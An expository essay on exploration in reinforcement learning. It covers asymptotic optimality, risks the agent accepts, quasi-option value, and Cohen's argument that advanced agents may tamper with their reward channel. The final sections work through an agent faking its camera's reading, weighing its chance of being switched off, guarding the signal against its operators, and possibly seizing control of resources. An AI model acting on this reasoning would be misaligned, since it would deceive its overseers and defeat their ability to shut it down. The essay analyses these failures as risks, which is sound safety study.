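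Thompson sampling can be very wasteful, judged by the agent's own credences. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of levers in which one is certain to pay slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the sure lever pays 0.99 and there are a hundred others, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls the sure lever every time. Over a hundred steps, it earns a total of 1 less than it would have by always pulling the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about fifty levers on average and earns about 50 less.

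BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out its rule for exploring. When the information gain it can expect from exploring exceeds a threshold, it drops the pursuit of reward and follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time. Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's credences, using KL divergence:

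Σ w(ν | after) · log [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

If an agent thinks causal graphs A and B are equally likely and then learns which one is correct, it gains one bit of information and has nothing more to learn about that question. The total information it can expect to gain over its lifetime can't exceed the uncertainty in its prior. If that uncertainty is finite, its bursts of exploration become less and less frequent.

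Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, decides randomly whether to explore. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next action on it. It never commits to finishing one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it doesn't become ever more far-sighted. An earlier theorem showed that this is impossible for deterministic policies. A random policy can do it because its probability of exploring can fall toward zero while it still explores infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* never stops, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

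BayesExp and Inq both take their exploration method from the knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises information gain and ignores reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that such agents eventually learn their environment perfectly. An older variant seeks surprising observations instead. This is a different goal in a noisy world, because a meter that shows random numbers would keep surprising the agent long after the agent could learn nothing more from it. Because a knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward, it has no trade-off to make between exploration and reward. It would avoid ruining the plant only if doing so left it less to learn.

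### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality requires a lot of exploration, even though it allows any number of early mistakes and sets no deadline. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper shows this with its "try everything" lemma, which applies to any behaviour that a program could specify, any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up, and any number *m*. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that behaviour for *m* steps in a row, starting from that kind of situation, infinitely many times.

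The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the plant has a pump the agent can run in reverse, and the gauge reads above 80 infinitely often. Suppose also that the agent reverses the pump three times at such moments and then never again. Now consider a second environment that matches the real plant until the fourth reversal and then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must approach the best attainable value there too. Whenever the gauge reads above 80, that value is 1, because the agent can get it by reversing the pump.

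But the agent never makes the fourth reversal, so it would have the same experiences in the rival as in the real plant. If its value in the real plant stays below 1 by some fixed margin, so does its value in the rival. The gap in the rival therefore fails to close at infinitely many moments, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument, with a different rival, rules out stopping after four reversals or a million. For behaviours that take several steps, the proof extends the result one step at a time.

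An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in every computable environment, however unlikely it considers that environment, so it has to test the rival environment even if its credence in it is one in a trillion. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it improbable and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

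For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the paper proves a similar lemma, restricted to situations that come up in a positive share of all steps.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem follows quickly. Call an event accessible if there is a fixed behaviour, a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often and a fixed probability ε above zero, such that following the behaviour for some set number of steps from that situation brings about the event with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent will follow this behaviour infinitely many times. Each time, the probability that the event has still not happened shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε. After *n* tries it is at most

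(1 − ε)ⁿ

which tends to zero. If reversing the pump has a 1% chance of wrecking the plant each time, the plant has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 reversals. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or at some point stops being accessible.

The theorem covers all events, including welcome ones such as a production record, but the paper's title refers to the agent's destruction. For that event, the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They grant that the word would be wrong for a chess program, whose inability to destroy itself is no handicap. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of ability if it lost every means of self-destruction, and they compare this to a mental hospital having to take away its patients'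 pens.

This part of the argument interprets the theorem and is weaker than the mathematics. An event also stops being accessible if its probability falls towards zero with each attempt. Suppose engineers reinforce the pump after every reversal, so that the risk of wrecking the plant is 1/4 the first time, then 1/8, then 1/16. The total risk over all time is less than 1/2. The agent can go on reversing the pump forever, and most people would call it well protected rather than incapacitated. The theorem is most worrying where the dangers stay the same however often the agent faces them.

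Researchers already knew that agents designed to lose little reward overall in environments without traps will fall into traps if there are any. The new result shows that this is also true of asymptotically optimal agents, which meet a weaker requirement because they only have to do as well as possible from wherever they end up. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake.

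### No heaven and no deadline

The proof needs the agent's value in the true environment to stay below the maximum of 1, because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum can ignore possible improvements, which could only be small. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Single rewards of 1 may still come infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the agent's effective horizon. In the valve example, the assumption holds if the valve never works, because the agent can then never get more than 1/2. It fails if the valve starts working at some step, because the agent can then collect 1 forever.

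Designers could use this to make the agent stop experimenting, by promising it maximal reward for the rest of time in a way it can recognise. The paper points out that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy. It also claims that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is within reach. For Thompson sampling, this goes beyond what Leike and colleagues proved. Cohen and colleagues class it as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues showed only that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero, and left weak asymptotic optimality open. The valve example makes the claim plausible, because a Thompson sampler there always has some chance of drawing an environment in which one more test is worthwhile.

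The theorem establishes that the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, but it sets no bound on when and gives no probability for the next year or the next million steps. A policy can depend on the length of the history, so an agent could obey its designers completely for a billion steps, then start exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem gives no reason to worry about such an agent if it is switched off before it starts exploring. Leike and colleagues see a tension between discounting and asymptotic optimality. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than fifty steps away carry about half a percent of the total weight, yet asymptotic optimality concerns only what happens in the limit.

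Simulations show the danger can also arise early. Cohen and colleagues put the three agents on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All three explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee, a new agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, avoided them. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and the results are averages over twenty runs. The comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show whether one would have stopped in time.

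### Why Bayes-optimality escapes

The danger comes from requiring success in every computable environment regardless of credence. Leike and Hutter had already warned, in their paper on bad priors, that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A Bayes-optimal agent weights the rival environment, where one more try leads to paradise, only by its credence in it. If that credence is low enough, the agent leaves the pump alone, so neither the lemma nor the theorem applies. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring once it no longer considers exploration worth the risk.

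Escaping the theorem is not the same as being safe, though. A dogmatic prior can tie a Bayes-optimal agent to any computable policy that it expects to pay even slightly, and the policy may be a harmful one. An agent with a sensible prior may also run a dangerous experiment before it stops. Suppose that opening the valve at step 0 could destroy the plant and end all reward, and that the agent gives this a credence of *q*, taken from the cases in which the valve would merely have done nothing. One test is then worth

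1/4 × 1 + (3/4 − *q*) × 0.45 = 0.5875 − 0.45*q*

which is more than the routine job's 0.5 as long as *q* is below about 19%. By its own credences, the agent does better to accept nearly a one-in-five chance of destroying the plant than never to open the valve.

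## When is an optimal experiment unsafe?

The agent that accepts nearly a one-in-five chance of destroying the plant has made no error, because the possible gain outweighs the probable loss under its own credences and reward. Whether other people should be content with this choice depends on how much risk the agent will take, what its reward leaves out, and whether any of its models is true.

### Risks the agent accepts

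Take the simplest test again: the agent opens the valve once, learns whether graph A or graph B holds, and uses the answer from then on. Now add a probability *d* that opening the valve ends all reward, whichever graph holds. (Cohen and colleagues suggest zero reward forever as one way to define an agent's destruction.) With credence p in graph A, a routine job that yields s and a discount factor g, testing is better than the routine job when

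(1 − d) · [p + (1 − p) · gs] / (1 − g) > s / (1 − g)

Solving for *d* gives the largest risk the agent will tolerate:

d < 1 − s / (p + (1 − p) · gs)

With *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.9, an agent whose credence in A is 0.2 will test as long as *d* is below about 10.7%. At a credence of 0.5, the threshold is about 31%.

| Discount factor g | Credence in A 0.05 | Credence in A 0.2 | Credence in A 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
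| 0.9 | no test | 10.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.99 | 3.9% | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 4.7% | 16.6% | 33.3% |

A more patient agent tolerates a higher risk of ruin, but only up to a ceiling. It hardly minds losing one step of routine work to a failed test, but ruin would lose it the whole future, which it values more than an impatient agent does. As g approaches 1, the highest risk it tolerates approaches p(1 − s) / (p + (1 − p)s), which is one in six for a credence of 0.2.

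The payoff from the agent's routine job matters much more. At a credence of 0.2 and g = 0.9, an agent whose job yields 0.2 will accept up to a 42% chance of ruin, while one whose job yields 0.7 will accept up to about 0.6%. An agent with little to lose is right, by its own standards, to take the larger risk.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

Suppose that the first opening of the valve also floods a neighbour's field, and that no sensor connected to the agent's reward measures the field. Call the neighbour's loss L, in the same units as the reward. The agent's break-even credence, with no risk of ruin, is still

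p > s(1 − g) / (1 − gs)

L doesn't appear in it, because the value equation adds up only the agent's own utility. If the reward did include the flood, the break-even credence would be

p > (s + L)(1 − g) / (1 − gs)

With s = 0.5, g = 0.9 and L = 2, the first formula gives a threshold of 9.1% and the second gives 45%. If the agent's credence in A is between the two, it runs a test that does more harm than good overall. If L is 5 or more, no credence in A could justify the flood, but the agent's threshold is still 9.1%.

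In terms of the influence diagrams described earlier, no path leads from the field to the agent's utility, so the agent has no incentive to flood the field or to prevent the flood. The same would be true if, instead of opening a valve, the agent opened up the equipment that delivers its reward and harmed someone whose losses the equipment didn't record.

Ruin can also harm other people far more than it harms the agent. At a credence of 0.2, the agent values the safe version of the test at 5.6 and the routine job at 5, so it will risk losing the 5 to gain 0.6. If the explosion that ends its reward would also do 50 units of harm to the town, the largest acceptable risk is 0.6 / (5.6 + 50), or about 1.1%, which is roughly a tenth of the risk the agent would accept.

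Even when the reward counts everyone's losses, an optimal experiment can still place those losses on particular people. *Exploring or Exploiting* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues) drew attention to autonomous systems that experiment on their users, including in infrastructure such as transportation. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem with a mathematical model in which a system serves users one after another and learns from the outcome of each choice. When the system gives someone an option that looks second-best in order to learn about it, that person bears the expected loss and later users benefit.

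Raghavan and colleagues also compared how a minority of users does on its own and as part of a larger population, in an example inspired by driving directions. With a standard algorithm that rates uncertain options optimistically, the minority's total loss stayed bounded when it used the system alone. When the majority joined, the minority's loss grew with the square root of the number of users. In a slight variation of the example, the majority's presence helped the minority by just as much. They proved that no algorithm can get close to the better of the minority's two results in every case. In their model, one policy is always best for everybody, so the two groups' interests conflict only while the system is still learning.

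### One answer, many uses

An answer is worth more to an agent that can use it in many places. Suppose that the agent runs *n* identical plants, whose valves all work in the same way, and tests the valve at one of them. That plant gives up a step of routine work, and all *n* plants benefit if graph A turns out to be true. With no risk of ruin, the break-even credence becomes

p > s(1 − g) / [1 − gs + (n − 1) · g(1 − s)]

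With s = 0.5 and g = 0.9, this is 9.1% for one plant, 1.1% for ten and 0.11% for a hundred. Running ten plants therefore has about the same effect as raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99.

The agent also becomes more tolerant of local disasters. Suppose the test can wreck only the plant where it takes place, and a wrecked plant reveals nothing. At a credence of 0.2, an agent with ten plants does better by testing than by never testing, even if the chance of wrecking the test plant is as high as 63%. For an agent with only one plant, the limit is 10.7%. The people who live beside the test plant face the larger risk and get none of the extra benefit.

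### When every model is wrong

All these calculations assume that either A or B is true. A Bayes-optimal agent may stop experimenting too early if one of its candidate models is true, but may never stop if they are all false.

In the example from Halpern and colleagues, the agent that switches forever between right and left is in this position. Both of its models are false, but neither rules out any result, so the agent never sees an observation it considered impossible, like the one that corrected the governor's belief about cobras. It therefore never uses its fallback credences, which might include the true model. Switching does no harm in the example, because the two actions are equally good. But if each switch had a fixed 1% chance of breaking a seal that neither model mentions, the seal would eventually break with probability 1, just as repeated exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates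 asymptotically optimal agents.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, describe a case in which an agent experiments endlessly because she is patient, and the experiments are expensive. A seller can set a low, middle or high price, coded −1, 0 and 1. She believes that her average profit from price *a* is either −a(a − 2), which is highest at the high price, or −a(a + 2), which is highest at the low one. Her true average profit is −a² − 0.3, and actual profit varies randomly around it.

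At the high price, her two models predict profits of 1 and −3. The true profit is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so the results count against the model under which the high price is optimal. The same happens at the low price with the model under which that price is optimal. At the middle price both models predict 0, so she learns nothing there.

When a seller is unsure which of two models is right, the middle price has the highest expected profit for the current period. An impatient seller eventually settles permanently on that price, with equal credence in each of two false models. A sufficiently patient seller never charges it, because she always expects a large gain from finding out which model is correct. She alternates between high and low prices forever and earns −1.3 on average, while the impatient seller earns −0.3.

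An agent with wrong models may still stop experimenting. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyse a Thompson sampler with two actions and two models that recommend different ones. If each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it, the agent settles on one model. Which one depends on chance and the agent's starting credences, so it may keep taking the worse action forever. If one model fits better whatever the agent does, the agent settles on that model. The agent's credences keep moving forever only if each action produces evidence against the model that recommends it, as in the cases of the seller and of right and left. Dai and colleagues also find that, as the number of models grows, the conditions for lasting doubt among all of them become harder to meet, at least when the models' errors are roughly symmetrical. An agent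 with many models is therefore more likely to settle on one or a few, though these may still be false.

### Putting a value on surprise

An agent might suspect that its list of models is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and colleagues extend their value equation to cover this. The agent gives each action *a* a probability z(a) of producing something that none of its models can explain, and gives such a discovery a value v\*. The action is then worth

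z(a) · v\* + (1 − z(a)) · Val(a)

Val(a) is the action's value under the known models, except that later steps also include a chance of surprise. The agent revises z(a) as it observes more.

Suppose the agent in the plant is certain that the valve does nothing, but suspects that its understanding is incomplete. With g = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the routine job is worth 5, and opening the valve once before going back to work is worth 4.5 if nothing surprising happens. If v\* is 8 and the routine job never produces surprises, the agent opens the valve when it thinks the chance of a surprise is above about 14%. If the routine job yields only 0.2 instead of 0.5, a chance above about 3% is enough. If it yields 0.9, the job is worth 9, which is more than v\*, so the agent leaves the valve alone. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the agent is drawn to novelty only when the options it understands are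 poor.

This could lead the dawn-ritual tribe to skip the ritual one morning, but it also gives agents a reason to try the things they understand least. The value v\* is a guess about outcomes the agent cannot describe, and it is the same for every action, so an unexpected discovery in a library counts the same as an unexpected explosion in a boiler room. A low v\* makes the agent cautious, and with v\* = 3 it would never open the valve in the hope of a surprise, but the equation does not determine whether v\* should be 3 or 8.

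### The case for waiting

Some reasons not to experiment follow from the same arithmetic. An agent that takes traps seriously assigns a larger *d*, and if *d* is above 10.7%, the agent with a credence of 0.2 leaves the valve alone. It doesn't need an extra rule against dangerous experiments to do this. It only needs to consider the danger possible and stand to lose something it values.

An agent has another reason to delay when a choice is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher studied land that nobody could restore after development. Welding the valve open might be the equivalent in the plant.

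Suppose that welding a valve yields 0.1 on this step. On the next step it yields 1 with probability 0.6 or −1 with probability 0.4, depending on the condition of a pipe. An inspector will report on the pipe before then. An unwelded valve yields 0, and there is no discounting.

- Welding now is worth 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.3.
- Waiting, but ignoring the report, is worth 0.2, because the agent would weld on the next step anyway.
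- Waiting and following the report is worth 0.6, because the agent would weld only if the pipe was sound.

An agent that overlooks the report will weld now. The report raises the value of waiting by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This increase is the quasi-option value, and an agent that takes it into account will wait.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this quantity can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem, and doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher also equates it with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments, but the two differ here. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is what learning adds if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving when one can learn.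 For the weld, that net value is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The agent should sometimes weld now even if the quasi-option value is positive. If welding yielded 0.5 on this step instead of 0.1, it would be worth 0.7 in total, which is more than the 0.6 from waiting, and the quasi-option value would still be 0.4. The argument covers only losses that the agent cares about. If the pipe's failure harms other people and leaves the reward at 0, welding now is worth 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 to the agent and waiting is worth 0.6, so the agent welds.

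A more basic limit is that the inspector's report arrives whether or not the agent acts. This matters most for an agent that is unsure of causal structure. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree with other economists, who had objected to Arrow and Fisher's conclusion, that the case for some development becomes stronger if only development can reveal its own consequences. They think this situation is less common than it seems. Drilling may be the only way to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land. The valve may well resemble the oil case. When graphs A and B predict the same records, more records of the same kind can't show the agent which graph is correct, so the prospect of learning favours a test.

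The test may not need to be large, however. If developing any amount of land reveals everything, as one of those economists assumed, the agent should never develop more than the minimum just to learn. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) makes the more realistic assumption that the chance of learning rises with the amount developed. Without the chance to learn by testing, the decision maker would develop either all of the land or none of it. The paper finds that this chance can lead to more preservation, because someone who would have developed everything may instead develop only a part to see what happens. Similarly, an agent that can open the valve a tenth of the way has less reason to open it fully, if a small opening is informative and less dangerous.

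### Letting the data come to the agent

Sometimes the agent can get the information without a deliberate experiment. Suppose that when the pressure still varied, a cleaning crew opened the valve on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pressure. If graph A is correct, the output was high on every cleaning day, whereas if graph B is correct, it was high on only about half of them. The agent could therefore tell which graph is correct from a long enough log of cleaning days, though not from ordinary records.

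An agent with a credence of 0.2 in A and g = 0.9 values a test with a 5% chance of ruin at 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.32, so it would rather test than do the routine job forever. If the crew's log will arrive on the next step, waiting for it is worth 5.81, even if opening the valve for the first time remains just as dangerous. The agent would wait up to nine steps for the log, then open the valve only if the log pointed to A. This would reduce its overall chance of ruin from 5% to 1%.

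Raghavan and colleagues studied a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best and never explores on purpose. In the worst case, it can settle on a poor option and keep getting poor results. But if the options that arrive vary slightly at random, the algorithm comes close to the best result that any algorithm could achieve on average, and the harm that the majority does to the minority almost disappears. The random variation supplies the comparisons that the algorithm would otherwise have to get by exploring.

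The algorithm doesn't need to explore deliberately, but it still has to intervene, because it learns from the effects of its own choices. The proof also assumes that rewards depend linearly on the visible features of each option. If the agent only watched, a hidden pressure that moves both valve and output would in effect break that assumption, and random variation in the pressure would produce more records that fit both graphs.

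### What better beliefs would change

Some of these dangers come from false beliefs. An agent that learned in places where every mistake was reversible may assume that *d*, the chance of ruin, is zero. At a credence of 0.2, it then values the test at 5.6 and prefers it to the routine job, which is worth 5. If the true chance of ruin is 30%, the test is worth only 3.92, and an agent told the true risk would choose the routine job. The patient seller would likewise choose the middle price if someone showed her the true profit curve.

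An agent that correctly believes the risk of ruin is 10% has no error in its estimate to fix. It will run the test, and one such test in ten will end in ruin. People who object to this want the agent to give ruin more weight than its reward function does.

When an agent's reward doesn't register a harm, more accurate beliefs can lead the agent to do more of that harm. Suppose graph A is true and opening the valve always floods the field. An agent with a 5% credence in A and a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the valve shut, so the field stays dry. If someone convinces the agent that A is true, it will open the valve at every step.

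Even where better beliefs would help, the agent may have no safe way to get them. The agent doesn't know the chance that opening the valve destroys the plant, because that chance is part of the causal structure it is unsure about. Unless it can learn from an engineer, the records of other plants or a smaller test, it can find out how dangerous opening the valve is only by opening it.

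## Why would an agent experiment on its own reward channel?

The agent in the plant is unsure what the valve does, but it takes for granted how output turns into reward. An agent in the real world would have to learn this too. Its reward arrives through a reward channel, the physical chain of sensors, people and machines that delivers the signal, and the agent may not know which link matters. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may come to believe that only the signal itself matters, which would give it a reason to take control of the channel.

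### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Designers who want a better world point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions change the number.

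After some time at work, the agent could explain its past rewards in two ways. Under the distal hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box, and so tracks the state of the world that the designers care about. Under the proximal hypothesis, its reward is the number that the camera sees, and so tracks the physical signal. The names come from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which asks what makes a perception of a tree about the tree rather than about the light that reaches the eye. Both hypotheses contain the chain

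state of the world → number on the box → number the camera sees

The distal hypothesis adds an arrow from the number on the box to the reward, while the proximal hypothesis adds one from the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing blocks or fools the camera, the two numbers are equal. Both hypotheses then predict every past reward equally well, just as graphs A and B predicted the same plant records. Any intervention on the valve was informative, but most interventions here don't help the agent tell the hypotheses apart. If the agent improves the world and the number on the box rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the camera reads 0.6 and both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.6. The agent could repeat such changes any number of times without learning which hypothesis is true.

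To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. It could write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. This intervention cuts the arrow from the box to the camera's view, so the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The reward will be 1 because the wiring runs through the camera, so the agent will reject the distal hypothesis.

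Allowing for equipment faults changes little. Suppose the agent thinks that, if the distal hypothesis were true, faults would still cause 1% of such tests to give a reward of 1. If faults are independent, each test that gives a reward of 1 multiplies the odds on the proximal hypothesis by 100, and three such results raise them from one in a million to even.

Every message about the agent's goal has to reach it through the channel, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the message itself. The agent could also test whether its reward is the number the camera sees, the number sent down a wire from the camera or the number in a certain memory cell. Each test would favour the candidate closer to the agent.

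Designers could try to teach the agent that faked rewards don't count, for example by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as false. Cohen answers that this would not rule out a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. He would like research on whether many such corrections could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for an agent ever to consider.

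The agent might not need to experiment. If a reflection once made the camera misread a 3 as an 8, and the reward followed the misreading, the agent's existing records are already evidence against the distal hypothesis. The accident serves the same purpose as the cleaning crew that opened the valve on a fixed schedule.

### How small a credence is enough

We can work out when the test is worthwhile in much the same way as for the valve. Let *q* be the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis, *s* the reward it gets at each step for honest work and *g* its discount factor. If the proximal hypothesis is true and nobody interferes, the agent can hold up the paper and collect 1 at every step. If it is false, the test costs the agent an amount *c* of reward, once, and the agent goes back to work. Testing is better when

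q / (1 − g) + (1 − q) · [s / (1 − g) − c] > s / (1 − g)

Solving for *q* gives the break-even credence:

q > c(1 − g) / [1 − s + c(1 − g)]

If the agent loses a whole step's reward by testing, *c* equals *s* and the formula is the same as for the valve, which gave 9.1% for *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.9. But holding up a sheet of paper is quick, and the box keeps showing its number in the meantime, so *c* may be much smaller. The table gives the break-even credence when *c* is 0.01.

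| Discount factor g | Work pays 0.5 | Work pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20% | 0.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.020% | 0.10% |
| 0.999 | 0.0020% | 0.010% |

With a discount factor of 0.999 and a test that reduces its reward by 0.01, an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 should try the paper even if it gives the proximal hypothesis only one chance in 50,000. Cohen has made the same point in reply to critics, arguing that even if the agent finds the intended reading of its reward quite a bit more plausible, it will probably try the other one just in case, provided that the test sacrifices little reward and the agent has a long future.

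The formula leaves out the people who run the agent. If they see it waving paper at its own camera, they may switch it off for good. If the test has no other downside, the agent should accept at most a q(1 − s) / [q + (1 − q)s] chance of being switched off. This is the ceiling calculated earlier for a very patient agent that risks ruin by opening the valve. For *s* = 0.5, it is about 1% when *q* is 0.01 and about one in 50,000 when *q* is one in 50,000. A tiny credence therefore justifies the test only if the agent has almost no risk of being caught or punished.

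### Guarding the signal

Learning that the proximal hypothesis is true is useful to the agent only if it can act on the answer. Suppose it holds up the paper permanently, and at each step there is a probability *h* that people notice and switch it off. Holding up the paper is then worth

1 / [1 − g(1 − h)]

With *g* = 0.999, honest work at 0.5 per step is worth 500. Holding up the paper is worth about 91 if *h*, the chance of discovery at each step, is 1%, about 500 if *h* is 0.1%, and 1,000 if *h* is zero. At 1%, the agent does better to keep working, even though it knows how to fake the number. Cohen expects this of any agent that can't yet resist its operators, because they would shut it down if it did anything that looked bad, and it would get less reward over the long term.

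If the agent can reduce *h* from 0.1% to zero, it gains 500, as much as honest work would bring it over its entire future, so it has a reason to protect the signal. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that the best policy under the proximal hypothesis would be to take over the world, if possible, and devote all available resources to ensuring that nothing ever interferes with the number the camera sees. The agent would even prepare for comets. Its reward includes no penalty for using energy, so it would use any amount to reduce the chance of losing the signal over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that people would lose, with none left for growing food.

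The interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily change a line of its own code. Cohen replied that this would not be enough, because an agent that set its reward memory to the maximum would still expect people to shut it down the next day. It would have to secure the computer as well. Once it was almost certain of maximal reward forever, the kind of heaven that the "try everything" theorem had to exclude, it would also have little reason to try anything new, such as breaking open its own hardware.

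An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, but it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which in this example means making the world better. If the reward came instead from someone typing in how satisfied they were, such an agent might leave the world alone, since a takeover might not satisfy that person.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, includes a toy version of the blocked camera. An agent on a grid with two blocks earns a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent pushes one block in front of the camera and can then collect the reward more than once. The researchers calculated this policy by value iteration, a method that works out the long-run value of every state of the grid, so the agent had nothing to find out. The example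 therefore shows what an agent can gain by tampering, but not the experiment that would lead it to tamper.

### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions. Put briefly:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on that understanding.
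3. It will probably not have a large inductive bias (a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing any evidence) towards the distal hypothesis and against the proximal one.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
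6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if it is possible to win.

The argument requires the agent to form hypotheses, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen supports this assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few runs of each game working out what earns reward. Cohen concedes that a system built for one narrow task could do well without such reasoning. The assumption is more plausible for an assistant that has to find out what each new client wants.

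A Bayes-optimal agent meets the assumption about rational learning by definition. Other agents may not, and Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that doesn't. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that meet it, unless someone makes a special effort to avoid this. But an agent that doesn't weigh the downsides of learning is not always safer. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually hold up the paper, however small its credence in the proximal hypothesis, unless it had already found another way to get near-maximal reward.

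The assumption about bias matters most, and Cohen thinks it fails for a program that only plays chess. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one about a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and records who won. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's starting credence for each extra bit needed to state it. In the example where the test sacrifices little reward and honest work earns 0.5, 16 extra bits are enough to deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.999, and 26 are enough at 0.999999. Describing the Earth and the computer would take far more bits than that, so the chess program has no reason to investigate.

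An agent that does useful work in the wider economy already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers. Picking out the camera in that model may take hardly more bits than picking out the box. In other settings, the proximal hypothesis might even be simpler, because "the patient is better" is harder to define than "the nurse pressed the green key".

Cohen also argues that an agent that rejects the proximal hypothesis without evidence would be less capable. If a video game rewards an agent for reaching a star that is always at the right-hand edge, the agent may learn to go right and keep doing so after the star moves. In Cohen's view, a more capable agent would keep both explanations in mind and test them. This argument is convincing for the star, but less so for the camera. An agent that never considers the proximal hypothesis does its designers' work just as well as one that considers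 it, and misses only the reward from tampering. Designers would therefore lose nothing by building in this one blind spot, if they knew how to do so without creating others. Both hypotheses fit ordinary records, so only an accident such as the misread digit would reveal the blind spot.

How much an agent must give up to run the test depends on its situation. It is hard to see how a chess program could affect its own reward channel by moving pawns. An agent with more options has more ways to run a test, and Cohen thinks a brilliant one would usually find a way that requires little sacrifice. He accepts that this assumption can fail for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because the experiment then takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. For any agent that people watch closely, the risk of discovery probably matters more than the time spent. There may also be no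 test to run. An agent that no longer received any reward, for example, would learn nothing by holding up sheets of paper.

The first four assumptions are enough to predict the experiment. The fifth, which is meant to show that the agent could then take control on a large scale, is less well supported. Being unable to prove a feat impossible is poor evidence that it is possible, and there are many feats that no theory forbids but engineers have never managed. But an agent with very many available plans needs only one to work. If none would, the agent may still test its camera, but it will then have to keep earning its reward honestly or settle for tampering that its operators don't notice.

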